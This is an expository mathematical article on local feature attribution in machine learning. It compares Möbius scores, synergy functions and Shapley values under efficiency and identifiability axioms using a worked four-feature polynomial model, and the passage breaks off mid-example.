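# Efficiency and identifiability as axioms for local feature attribution

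## Local attribution and the two properties

A local attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by assigning a number to each input feature. Global measures of importance, by contrast, describe how a model behaves over a whole dataset. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant. The attribution assigns one number to the applicant's income, another to their existing debts, and so on, with each number representing how far that feature moved the score up or down. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also uses loan decisions as its example.

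Some schemes score sets of features as well as single features, because features often act jointly. *The Weighted Möbius Score* (Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) gives the example of "not" and "bad", which together lead a sentiment model to an output that neither word would produce alone. A score for the pair shows this joint effect, which separate scores for the two words would hide.

Dozens of attribution schemes exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreements are hard to settle because real tasks rarely come with a known correct attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, looked for an empirical test, but every test they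 could think of failed to separate the faults of the attribution method from misbehaviour of the model and artefacts of the altered inputs used in the test. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that one can prove or refute for a method without reference to any dataset.

Efficiency and identifiability are two such properties. Roughly, a scheme is efficient if its scores add up to the full amount being attributed, and identifiable if each set of features gets a score equal to what that set contributes to the model's output. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld claim both properties for the plain Möbius score, which assigns a number to every set of features. Their weighted Möbius scores are weighted sums of these numbers, and not all of them have both properties. Stating either property exactly requires defining what it means for a feature to be absent.

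### From a prediction to a value function

The obvious way to find out what a feature contributes is to run the model without it. Most models do not permit this. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, point out, a model built for a fixed list of features needs all of them to make any prediction, so removal has to be simulated by some convention. The simplest convention overwrites the feature with a neutral value from a fixed reference input, the baseline. For a network that recognises objects, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest an all-black image; for text they suggest a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode a word. They defend the baseline by appeal to how people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened had the cause been absent. (Other conventions average over many replacement values, and they belong with the discussion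 of reference values.)

With a baseline in hand, the model has an output for every subset of the features. Call the input x, the baseline x′, and let S be any set of features. Build a mixed input that takes its values from x for the features in S and from x′ for all the others, which is also the construction in *Aumann-SHAP* (2026). The value function v(S) is the model's output on that mixed input minus its output on the baseline:

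v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) − f(x′)

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call this quantity the feature isolation score. It is 0 when S is empty and equals the difference between the prediction and the baseline prediction when S contains every feature. Sundararajan and Najmi do not subtract f(x′), so their v(∅) is the baseline prediction and their formulas differ from the ones below by that constant.

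One small model serves for all the schemes:

f(x) = 1 + 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₂ + 12x₁x₂x₃x₄

The input is (1,1,1,1) and the baseline is (0,0,0,0), where it stays until the section on reference values. The prediction is 25 and the baseline prediction is 1, so there are 24 units to account for. Four features make sixteen subsets, and these are enough to show the pattern:

| Features present | Mixed input | Output | v(S) |
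|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0,0,0) | 1 | 0 |
| {1} | (1,0,0,0) | 5 | 4 |
| {2} | (0,1,0,0) | 3 | 2 |
| {3,4} | (0,0,1,1) | 1 | 0 |
| {1,2} | (1,1,0,0) | 13 | 12 |
| {1,2,3} | (1,1,1,0) | 13 | 12 |
| {1,2,3,4} | (1,1,1,1) | 25 | 24 |

Features 1 and 2 raise the output by 4 and 2 separately and by 12 together, which is 6 more than the sum of their separate effects. Adding either feature 3 or feature 4 alone to that pair doesn't change the output, but adding both raises it by another 12.

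These extra amounts are the model's interaction terms. The interaction term of a set is the part of the output that vanishes when any feature in the set goes to its baseline value. We use the same name for single features, although nothing interacts there. In the shared model, the term is 4 for {1}, 2 for {2}, 6 for {1,2}, 12 for {1,2,3,4} and 0 for the other eleven non-empty sets. The order of a set or a term is the number of features in it. The model's highest-order non-zero term is the 12, which has order 4, so it is an order-4 model. A scheme of order k scores sets of at most k features.

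A term's order is the number of features it depends on, not its polynomial degree. In an example from Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld, β₁x₁ and β₃x₁² both depend only on feature 1, so they count together as one term of order 1.

Once the input and the baseline are fixed, any model has exactly one list of interaction terms, even a model as opaque as a neural network. This follows from a result in game theory about unanimity games. A unanimity game is a value function that equals 1 when all members of some set T are present and 0 otherwise. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes it as a game that a single pure interaction among the members of T completely determines. Sarpong and Commey state that the unanimity games form a basis for all value functions that equal 0 when no features are present, so every such function is a weighted sum of them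 in exactly one way. For example, the value function of the shared model is 4 times the unanimity game for {1}, plus 2 times the one for {2}, 6 times the one for {1,2} and 12 times the one for {1,2,3,4}. These weights are the model's interaction terms, and the Möbius score computes them from v.

### Efficiency

Write A(S) for the score that a scheme gives to the set S. The scheme is efficient if, for every model and every input,

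the sum of A(S) over all scored sets = f(x) − f(x′)

Efficiency requires the scores on the shared model to sum to 24. If a scheme scores only single features, the sum includes only those scores. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) extends the requirement from single features to sets of features. Papers on neural networks usually call this property "completeness".

The feature scores add up to 24, not 25, because the remaining 1 is in the output whichever features are present. If a model outputs 1 for every input, a rule that shared out the whole prediction would have to credit some feature with that 1, although none of them affects the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adds a separate constant, φ₀, which with a single baseline is the baseline prediction. In its version of efficiency, called local accuracy, φ₀ plus the feature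 scores equals the prediction (1 + 24 = 25), so the features still share only the difference between the prediction and the baseline.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld write, slightly loosely, that the model's prediction decomposes completely into the scores. But their value function subtracts the baseline prediction, and in their polynomial example the constant β₀ is not assigned to any set. The discrepancy is negligible when the baseline prediction is close to zero, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend choosing such a baseline.

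The value of efficiency is less clear. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan present it as a sanity check that a method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and they think it matters most when people use the output as a quantity, such as an insurance premium, rather than only to pick the top label. Sundararajan and Najmi treat it as part of the framing of the problem, since anyone dividing up a difference wants the shares to add up to it. Both defences are modest and seem right. Efficiency is a single equation, so when a scheme scores all fifteen non-empty sets of the shared model, efficiency fixes only the total of the fifteen scores.

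Other axioms narrow the choice, though not always to one scheme. For single features, the Shapley value is the only efficient scheme that is also linear and symmetric and gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes the output. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) explains that the same axioms do not single out one index for sets of features, and that the Shapley-Taylor index needs a further axiom about how to distribute interactions. Since several indices are efficient, one also has to ask whether they assign their scores to the right sets.

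*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) defines completeness relative to one chosen baseline and notes that other work often requires it for every baseline. The two versions impose the same equation when the baseline is fixed.

### Identifiability in three grades

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld state identifiability as the property that the Möbius score of a set "identifies the highest-order interaction within that set". They add that in a regression model with interaction terms, each set's score equals the corresponding terms in the model.

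This statement is informal, not one of the paper's numbered definitions, and it can mislead if read literally. In the shared model, the highest-order interaction within the set {1,2,3} is the one between features 1 and 2, worth 6, yet {1,2,3} has no interaction term of its own and its Möbius score is 0. Judging by the remark about regression, the statement must refer to the interaction that involves all members of the set. Even so, it describes one particular score and gives no guidance on how to judge a scheme that stops at pairs. Most schemes have to stop at some set size, because twenty features form more than a million non-empty sets.

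Three formal versions, or grades, cover the cases that come up. Neither the grades nor their names are Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld's.

*Full recovery* means that, for every model, the score of every set equals its interaction term. For the shared model, this requires scores of 4 for {1}, 2 for {2}, 6 for {1,2}, 12 for {1,2,3,4} and 0 for every other set. No scheme of order 2 satisfies this, because it does not score {1,2,3,4}.

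*Recovery up to order k* means that every score equals its interaction term whenever the model has no term of order above k. For k = 2, the condition does not apply to the shared model, because its last term, 12, has order above 2. Without that term, a scheme with this property must return 4, 2 and 6 for the remaining terms and 0 for every other single feature and pair.

Theorem 8 of *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) supports this grade. A generalized additive model of order n is a sum of functions that each use at most n features. The theorem shows that three of the indices tested later (n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap) recover such a model when computed at order n. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) contains a two-feature instance, where the first feature contributes x₁, the second contributes nothing alone,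 and the pair contributes an amount I. At order 2, all three indices return x₁, 0 and I.

*Top-term recovery* means that a scored set gets its interaction term as its score whenever no larger set containing it has a term. In the shared model, every smaller set lies inside {1,2,3,4}, so the condition fixes only the full set's score, at 12, and does not constrain a scheme of order 2. Without the last term, {1,2} must get 6 and any scored set that contains feature 3 or 4 must get 0. The scores of {1} and {2} remain open because both sets lie inside {1,2}, which has a term. Recovery up to order 2 would fix those scores at 4 and 2.

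### Right totals and right terms

Efficiency and identifiability can come apart in both directions. Here are two invented lists of scores for the shared model, next to the true terms:

| Set | Interaction term | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| {2} | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| {3} | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| {4} | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| the other nine sets | 0 | 0 | 0 |
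| Sum | 24 | 24 | 33 |

List A has a perfect total and is useless as an account of the model. It credits everything to features 3 and 4 taken singly, neither of which changes the output by itself, and it gives nothing to any of the four sets that do have a term. Someone who checked only the sum would pass it. List B gets the interaction of all four features exactly right, which is all that top-term recovery requires on this model, and overshoots the total by 9. (A single list can refute a grade but never establish it, since each grade covers many models.)

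Full recovery is the exception to this independence. A scheme that returns every interaction term is efficient because the terms always sum to f(x) − f(x′). Recovery up to order k guarantees efficiency only for models with no interactions above order k.

Outside that range the two properties conflict. If a scheme of order 2 reports the correct 4, 2 and 6 on the shared model, its scores sum to 12. To reach 24, it has to assign the other 12 units to single features and pairs, and at least one score must then be wrong because the model has no terms there to match them. The conflict comes from requiring scores for sets of one or two features to account fully for an order-4 model, so it affects every formula. Much of the difference between the schemes is in where they put those 12 units.

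The tests cover eight schemes. The Möbius score assigns a number to every set of features, and the Shapley value assigns one to each feature. Four indices extend the Shapley value to sets of limited size: the Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values, the Shapley-Taylor index, and the Faith-Shap index (*Faith-Shap*, 2022). Integrated Gradients and its extension to pairs, Integrated Hessians, use the model's derivatives instead of v. A worked example on a language-model prompt adds two more scores, the total indirect effect and ArchAttribute.

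## The Möbius score: one number for every set of features

The Möbius score works upward from the smallest sets to the largest. Each set gets whatever part of v(S) its own subsets have not already explained:

d(∅) = 0

d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), summed over all T strictly inside S

On the shared model, the calculation runs as follows:

| Set | v(S) | Scores of smaller sets inside it | d(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
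| {1} | 4 | none | 4 |
| {2} | 2 | none | 2 |
| {3}, {4} | 0 | none | 0 |
| {1,2} | 12 | 4 + 2 | 6 |
| {1,3}, {1,4} | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| {2,3}, {2,4} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {3,4} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} | 12 | 4 + 2 + 6 | 0 |
| {1,3,4} | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| {2,3,4} | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 24 | 4 + 2 + 6 | 12 |

The last column reproduces the model's interaction terms.

Several fields use this number under different names. In game theory, where features are players and a set of features is a coalition, it is the Harsanyi dividend, the surplus a coalition earns beyond what its smaller coalitions account for. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld point out this equivalence and identify a related quantity in causal mediation analysis, which studies how a cause acts through intermediate variables. They extend that field's "mediated interaction effect", previously defined for two or three intermediate variables,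 to any number. Numerical analysts use the anchored decomposition, which *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces back at least to work by Sobol' in 1969.

### Why the scores add up

The recursion is awkward in proofs, because each score depends on all the smaller ones. A closed formula gets d(S) directly from v. Write |S| for the number of features in S:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S

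So the score adds v(S), subtracts the values of the subsets with one feature fewer, adds those with two fewer, and so on. For {1,2,3} this gives 12 − (12 + 4 + 2) + (4 + 2 + 0) − 0 = 0. For all four features, the values of the four triples sum to 30, those of the six pairs to 24 and those of the single features to 6, so the score is 24 − 30 + 24 − 6 = 12.

The formula agrees with the recursion by Möbius inversion, a generalisation of the inclusion-exclusion rule for counting. The claim is that the alternating sums add back up to v:

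Σ d(T), summed over all T ⊆ S, = v(S), for every set S

To prove it, we substitute the formula for each d(T) and collect the terms containing each v(U). The value v(U) appears once for every set T with U ⊆ T ⊆ S, with sign (−1)^(|T|−|U|). If U = S, there is one such T and the multiplier is 1. If U is smaller than S, then S contains a feature i that U does not, and the sets between U and S form pairs that differ only in whether they contain i. The two sets in each pair have opposite signs, so the multiplier is 0 and only v(S) remains. (*Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions* (2018) rearranges the sums in much the same way for functions of continuous variables.) Moving the scores of the smaller sets to the other side of the equation gives back the recursion.

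When S contains every feature, the Möbius scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), which is efficiency. On the shared model, this sum is 4 + 2 + 6 + 12 = 24.

But the identity holds for every S, and this is a much stronger fact than efficiency. With the baseline prediction added back, it gives the model's output on any mixed input:

f(x on S, x′ elsewhere) = f(x′) + Σ d(T), summed over all T ⊆ S

Setting feature 4 to its baseline value removes the 12 from the sum, which leaves 1 + 4 + 2 + 6 = 13. With only features 1, 3 and 4 present, the formula gives 1 + 4 = 5. Both results match the model's outputs. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this property universal matching and requires it of any interactions meant to represent how a network reaches its outputs.

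Universal matching catches errors that checking only the total would miss. List A from the previous section gave feature 3 a score of 15 and feature 4 a score of 9. Adding up its scores in the same way gives an output of 25 when only those two features are present, but the model outputs 1.

For a model with n features, efficiency is one equation, while universal matching is a system of 2ⁿ − 1 equations, one per non-empty set, with as many unknown scores. The recursion solves them in order, and each equation determines one new score, so the Möbius scores are the only solution. *Möbius transforms and Shapley values for vector-valued functions* (2025) proves that v and d also determine each other on networks of one-way links without loops, which are far more general than the subsets of a feature list.

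### Why the scores match the model's terms

Suppose that someone has written the model as its baseline prediction plus a sum of functions g_T, one for each non-empty set T. Each g_T depends only on the features in T and vanishes as soon as any of them takes its baseline value. Now evaluate the model on the mixed input for a set S. If T lies inside S, all the features of T have their input values and g_T contributes its full amount g_T(x). If T has a feature outside S, that feature is at baseline and g_T contributes nothing. Hence

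v(S) = Σ g_T(x), summed over all non-empty T ⊆ S

The Möbius scores are the only solution to these equations, so d(T) = g_T(x) for every T, which is full recovery.

The argument covers every model because every model has such a form. Let g_T be the Möbius score of T as a function of the input. If a feature i in T has its baseline value, the mixed inputs with and without i are the same, so the alternating sum cancels in pairs to 0. *Constructive Approximation of High-Dimensional Functions with Small Efficient Dimension* (2024) gives the matching uniqueness theorem for continuous functions. By that theorem, any full decomposition whose parts vanish at the "anchor" (that literature's word for the baseline) is the anchored decomposition.

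Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld illustrate recovery with a quadratic regression model:

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₁² + β₄x₂² + β₅x₁x₂

Removing a feature here means setting it to 0. With only feature 1 present, the output rises by β₁x₁ + β₃x₁², so that is the score of {1}. Similarly, the score of {2} is β₂x₂ + β₄x₂². With both present, the output rises by the sum of all five terms, and subtracting the two single scores leaves β₅x₁x₂ as the score of {1, 2}.

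The linear and squared parts of x₁ count as one term, so they can cancel. Let β₁ = 2, β₃ = −1 and x₁ = 2. The linear part contributes 4 and the squared part −4, so feature 1 gets a score of 0 at this input, although its score is non-zero at every other non-zero value of x₁. Identifiability in this sense is weaker than in statistics, where a parameter is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it. The Möbius score for one input recovers the value of each term at that input, but not the coefficients.

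For smooth models, the Möbius score can also be computed from the Taylor series, which expands the model around the baseline into products of powers such as (x₁ − x₁′)²(x₂ − x₂′), with coefficients that come from the derivatives at the baseline. The Möbius score of S is the sum of all terms that involve every feature in S and no other feature. For example, the model x₁·exp(x₂) with baseline (0,0) has a series that begins x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂²/2. The score of {1} is x₁, and the score of {1,2} is the sum of the remaining terms, x₁(exp(x₂) − 1). The recursion gives the same scores without derivatives, using v({1}) = x₁, v({2}) = 0 and v({1,2}) = x₁·exp(x₂).

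Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld state this for the Taylor polynomial of a model, so it is exact for the model only if the polynomial leaves no remainder. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, prove that the grouped Taylor terms equal the Harsanyi dividends, and they describe fourteen attribution methods as different ways of dividing these amounts among individual features. They acknowledge that the expansion does not apply to networks built from ReLU units, whose response has a kink, so they use a smooth approximation. The Möbius score needs only the model's outputs on mixed inputs, so it works for ReLU networks without this approximation.

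### The weighted family

Most other schemes start from the Möbius scores and redistribute them. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld define the weighted Möbius score as

A(S) = Σ w(S,T) d(T), summed over all T

where the weight w(S,T) is the share of T's Möbius score that the scheme gives to S. The weights are the same for every model. The Shapley value, for instance, gives each feature in T a share of 1/|T|. Any scheme that computes its scores as fixed weighted sums of the values v(S) belongs to this family, because each v(S) is itself a sum of Möbius scores.

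The weights form a table with a row for each scored set S and a column for each non-empty set T. Column T lists the weight of T's Möbius score in the score of each S, and row S lists the weights used to compute the score of S.

Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld call the weights faithful if w(S,T) = 0 whenever S and T have no feature in common. The condition is meant to credit an interaction only to the features involved in it, but it is looser than that. It allows {1,3} to receive part of the interaction between features 1 and 2 because {1,3} contains feature 1, even though feature 3 is not involved. It also doesn't limit the size of the shares, so faithfulness guarantees neither efficiency nor any grade of identifiability.

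Both of those properties translate into conditions on the weights. The derivations all use a model with a single term, the product of the features in T. With input values of 1 and baseline values of 0, this model has d(T) = 1 and a Möbius score of 0 for every other set. Therefore A(S) = w(S,T), and the scheme's scores are column T of the table.

When we add up all the scores a scheme assigns, each d(T) is multiplied by the total of column T. If every column sums to 1, the scores sum to Σ d(T), which is f(x) − f(x′), as efficiency requires. If some column T sums to another number c, the scores for the single-term model for that T sum to c, but efficiency requires 1. So a scheme is efficient for every model exactly when the weights given out from each non-empty T sum to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) interpret efficiency the same way in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, but they let the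 weights depend on the input and on the form of the interaction, which allows for methods that use derivatives.

Full recovery requires A(S) = d(S) on every model, including the single-term ones. On the single-term model for T, A(S) is w(S,T), and d(S) is 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise. The weights must therefore be 1 for S = T and 0 otherwise, which are the weights of the Möbius score. Conversely, any scheme with these weights has full recovery. Every column sums to 1, so full recovery implies efficiency.

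Full identifiability therefore implies efficiency and allows only one scheme. This also holds outside the weighted family, because full recovery determines the score of every set. Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld list efficiency and identifiability as separate merits of the Möbius score, but its efficiency follows from its full identifiability.

The weaker grades constrain fewer columns. Recovery up to order k concerns only models whose terms involve at most k features, so it constrains the columns for sets T of at most k features and leaves the columns for larger T free. In each constrained column, the single-term model forces w(T,T) = 1 and w(S,T) = 0 for every other scored set S.

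Top-term recovery applies to the score of a set S in every model where no larger set containing S has a term. In these models, the score must equal the term of S, whatever terms other sets have. So w(S,S) = 1, and w(S,T) = 0 for every T that does not contain S. The only free weights are those for sets T that contain S and at least one more feature.

| Property | Condition on the weights, for non-empty T |
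|---|---|
| Efficiency | for every T, the weights w(S,T) sum to 1 over all scored S |
| Full recovery | w(S,T) = 1 if S = T, and 0 otherwise |
| Recovery up to order k | the same condition, but only for T with at most k features |
| Top-term recovery | w(S,S) = 1, and w(S,T) = 0 unless T contains S |

Neither of the weaker grades implies the other. A scheme of order 1 could report single-feature terms correctly but give the interaction between features 2 and 3 to feature 1. It would then have recovery up to order 1 but not top-term recovery. A scheme of order 2 could report every pair's interaction in full and also give half of it to each member of the pair. That scheme can have top-term recovery, but it fails recovery up to order 2. Most schemes give shares of T only to subsets of T, and for these, recovery up to order k implies top-term recovery.

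Efficiency adds a constraint to both. With recovery up to order k, the columns for sets of at most k features already sum to 1, and efficiency requires every larger interaction to be divided in full among the scored sets. For example, if a scheme stops at pairs in the shared model, column {1,2,3,4} must sum to 1 over the four single features and six pairs, so together they receive all 12 units. With top-term recovery, a scored set T already keeps all of its own Möbius score. Efficiency then requires the shares of that score given to its smaller subsets to sum to 0, so a positive share for one requires a negative share for another.

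### Synergy functions and the claim of uniqueness

Everything so far concerns one input at a time. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn let the input vary and call the resulting function, the Möbius score of S at each input, the synergy function of S. Take their example, with numbers substituted for the letters: F(x₁,x₂) = 5 + 3x₁² + 2 sin x₂ + 7x₁x₂², with baseline (0,0). The synergy function of {1} is 3x₁², that of {2} is 2 sin x₂, and that of {1,2} is 7x₁x₂². The synergy function of the empty set is the constant 5, because they do not subtract the baseline prediction first.

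They define a pure interaction of S as a function that depends on every feature in S and on no other, and that equals 0 whenever one of those features is at baseline. They then prove that every function of continuous inputs splits into pure interactions in exactly one way, with the synergy functions as the pieces. As mathematics this is close to the older results on the anchored decomposition. Their more distinctive contribution is an argument from axioms about scores. Suppose that a method scores every set of features and satisfies four conditions:

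- Completeness, that is, efficiency.
- Null feature: a set scores 0 if it contains a feature that the model ignores.
- Linearity of zero-valued functions: if S scores 0 on some function, adding that function to the model leaves the score of S unchanged.
- Baseline test for interactions: if the output stays constant however the features in S vary, as long as all other features are at baseline, then S scores 0.

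According to their theorem, the synergy function is the only such method.

The proof follows the recursion. Let F_S be the model with every feature outside S held at baseline. The difference F − F_S is 0 whenever those features are at baseline, so S scores 0 on it by the baseline test. Linearity then gives S the same score on F as on F_S. Since F_S ignores the features outside S, only subsets of S can have non-zero scores on it, by the null-feature condition. By completeness, these scores sum to F_S(x) − F_S(x′), which is v(S). The score of S must therefore be v(S) minus the scores of its proper subsets, which the same argument has already determined.

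Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also adapt the baseline test to schemes that stop at order k. If a pure interaction involves at most k features, the scheme must not assign any of it to a smaller set. Together with efficiency, linearity and the null-feature condition, this requirement amounts to recovery up to order k.

The claim of uniqueness depends heavily on the baseline test, as an alternative way of counting interactions shows. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), which studies the interactions that language models share, uses two kinds. An AND interaction is active only when all the features in its set are present, as with the Möbius score. An OR interaction is active when at least one of them is present. The study splits the model's output into one part for each kind, and the two kinds together reproduce the output on every masked input, just as the Möbius scores do.

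OR interactions could do this alone. For the model x₁x₂ at input (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the list would assign 1 to {1}, 1 to {2} and −1 to {1,2}. This gives the correct output both when only feature 1 is present, since the interactions of {1} and {1,2} are active and cancel to 0, and when both features are present, since all three are active and sum to 1. In general, each non-empty subset S of T receives d(T) with weight +1 if S has an odd number of features and −1 if it has an even number. These weights sum to 1 for every T, so the OR-only list is efficient. It is also linear, and it gives 0 to any set that contains a null feature. The only one of the four conditions it breaks is the baseline test, because it credits feature 1 with 1 unit although feature 1 does nothing while feature 2 is absent.

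That is a good reason to prefer the Möbius score for x₁x₂, but the case is weaker for a model that outputs 1 if at least one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. The Möbius scores for this model are 1 for each feature and −1 for the pair, while the OR-only list has a single non-zero entry, 1 for the pair. It is hard to argue that the Möbius scores describe the model better. The uniqueness theorem is sound, but it depends on the choice to define an interaction as an effect that disappears when any one member of the set is missing. Identifiability depends on the same choice, because the test it applies to every scheme is whether the scheme recovers terms of this kind.

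The theorem also depends on the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the baseline test by treating a feature's baseline value as its absence. They allow that some models may have no baseline with that meaning, in which case methods of this type may be a poor choice. There are also other ways to decompose a function. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* notes that many decompositions are possible and that the best known is the functional analysis of variance, which averages over the remaining features, while the anchored decomposition fixes them at reference values.

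### The price of a complete list

A model with n features has 2ⁿ − 1 Möbius scores. According to *Learning to Understand* (2024), computing them takes 2ⁿ runs of the model, plus arithmetic that grows as n·2ⁿ even with a divide-and-conquer method like the fast Fourier transform. That is 1,024 runs for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. In a master's thesis also titled *The Weighted Möbius Score*, Jiang (2023) calls this exponential growth a current bottleneck of the framework. Estimation can reduce the number of runs, but someone still has to read the scores. A bank using ten entries from a loan application would have 1,023 scores to give the applicant, which is hardly practical.

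The list would be readable if nearly all the scores were close to 0. Ren and colleagues find this pattern in networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional point clouds. They count a score as salient if its absolute value exceeds 5% of the largest absolute value. In three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B), the scores of large sets were usually close to 0 as well. Ren and colleagues also prove that relatively few interactions matter if three conditions hold: the network has no interactions above some order, its average confidence rises as fewer features are masked, and masking does not reduce that confidence too sharply.

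The experiments are encouraging, but the proof is less so because its first condition assumes away the large sets, which make up much of the list. Small scores can also add up. For example, a thousand scores with the same sign, each 1% of the largest, sum to ten times the largest. An explanation that shows only the salient scores is therefore only approximately efficient.

Scoring only single features is the more common way to shorten the list. This cuts the list from 2ⁿ − 1 numbers to n, but makes full recovery impossible for any model with more than one feature.

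## The Shapley value: one number per feature

The Shapley value scores a feature by the average amount that it adds to the output when it joins a set of features already present. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way for players to divide what they earn together. For a model with n features, the score of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S that do not contain i

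The factorials come from counting orders. Suppose we switch the features from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, in random order, and credit each feature with the change in output when we switch it. The fraction in the formula is the probability that the features switched before i are exactly those in S.

On the shared model, adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives them credits of 4, 8, 0 and 12. The reverse order gives feature 1 a credit of 22, feature 2 a credit of 2, and features 3 and 4 no credit. The credits sum to 24 in every order, because each step starts from the value where the previous one ended. The Shapley value is an average of these lists of credits, so it also sums to 24 and is therefore efficient.

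Feature 1 adds 4 in the half of the orders where it comes before feature 2, 22 in the quarter where it comes last, and 10 in the remaining quarter. Its score is therefore 2 + 5.5 + 2.5 = 10. The same reasoning gives feature 2 a score of 1 + 5 + 2 = 8. Features 3 and 4 each add 12 when they come last and nothing otherwise, so each scores 3.

### The axioms and the equal split

Shapley's case for this average rests on four axioms:

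- Efficiency: the scores sum to v of the full set.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Null player (or dummy): a feature that never changes the output scores 0.
- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores, and multiplying a model by a constant multiplies its scores by that constant.

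Exactly one rule satisfies all four, according to the classical theorem that *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) restates. The argument is short, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) sketches it. Take the unanimity game for a set T, whose full value is 1. Features outside T are null players and score 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they score the same, and by efficiency they share the 1. Each therefore gets 1/|T|. Every value function is a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the Möbius scores as weights, so linearity settles all other cases:

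φ(i) = Σ d(T)/|T|, summed over all T that contain i

The Shapley value splits each Möbius score equally among the features in its set. Averaging over random orders gives the same split. When a feature joins, the output gains the Möbius score d(T) of every set T that the feature completes, so d(T) goes to whichever member of T arrives last. Since each member is equally likely to be last, each receives an equal share of d(T) on average.

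On the shared model, only four sets have anything to split:

| Set | Möbius score | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 24 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 3 |

Many other rules for single features are efficient too. *Beyond Shapley Values* (Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier, 2025) describes two large families of them. One gives the random orders unequal probabilities, for instance to reflect prior knowledge about which features cause which. The other splits each Möbius score among the features in its set, using any non-negative shares that sum to 1. A rule that uses only the order 1, 2, 3, 4 belongs to the first family. It would credit feature 4 with 12 and feature 3 with nothing, although the two are interchangeable in the model.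 Symmetry rules this out. It seems a sensible default when nothing distinguishes the features, but it is a separate choice from efficiency.

### What a single number per feature leaves out

Consider a second model, with the same input and baseline:

1 + 10x₁ + 8x₂ + 3x₃ + 3x₄

It has no interactions, so its Shapley values are simply its coefficients: 10, 8, 3 and 3. These are also the scores of the shared model, yet the two models behave differently as soon as a feature is missing:

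| Features present | Shared model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 5 | 11 |
| {3,4} | 1 | 7 |
| {1,2} | 13 | 19 |
| {1,2,3} | 13 | 22 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 25 | 25 |

Removing feature 4 lowers the output of the shared model by 12 units and that of the additive model by 3. A reader who sees only the scores cannot tell which drop to expect. The reader also cannot recover any interaction term, because feature 1's score of 10 could be 4 + 3 + 3, 10 on its own, or any other combination with that sum. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* draws the same conclusion, and adds that a feature can score 0 while being in several interactions with different signs. In the model x₁ − 2x₁x₂ at (1,1), for example, feature 1 gets 1 from its own term and −1 from its half of the interaction, which sum to 0.

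Four Shapley values cannot determine fifteen Möbius scores, so there is an eleven-dimensional space of changes to v that leave all four values unchanged. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, call this null space "excessively large" and expect it to contain differences that matter.

Computing other kinds of average can recover some of the missing information. The Banzhaf value, for instance, gives every set S the same weight instead of going by random orders. It gives feature 1 a score of 8.5 on the shared model and 10 on the additive one, so it distinguishes the two models. (It isn't efficient, since its four scores on the shared model sum to 18.) The Shapley and Banzhaf values are both semivalues. A semivalue is any average of a feature's contributions in which the weights are non-negative and depend only on how many features are already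 present. In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) proves that all semivalues together determine, for each feature and each set size, only the total of the Möbius scores of the sets of that size that contain the feature. With n features, that comes to n² − n + 1 independent numbers, which is 13 out of 15 for four features but only 91 out of 1,023 for ten.

Even the two missing numbers are enough to hide the pair {1,2} of the shared model. Replace its term 6x₁x₂ with

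5x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ − x₃x₄

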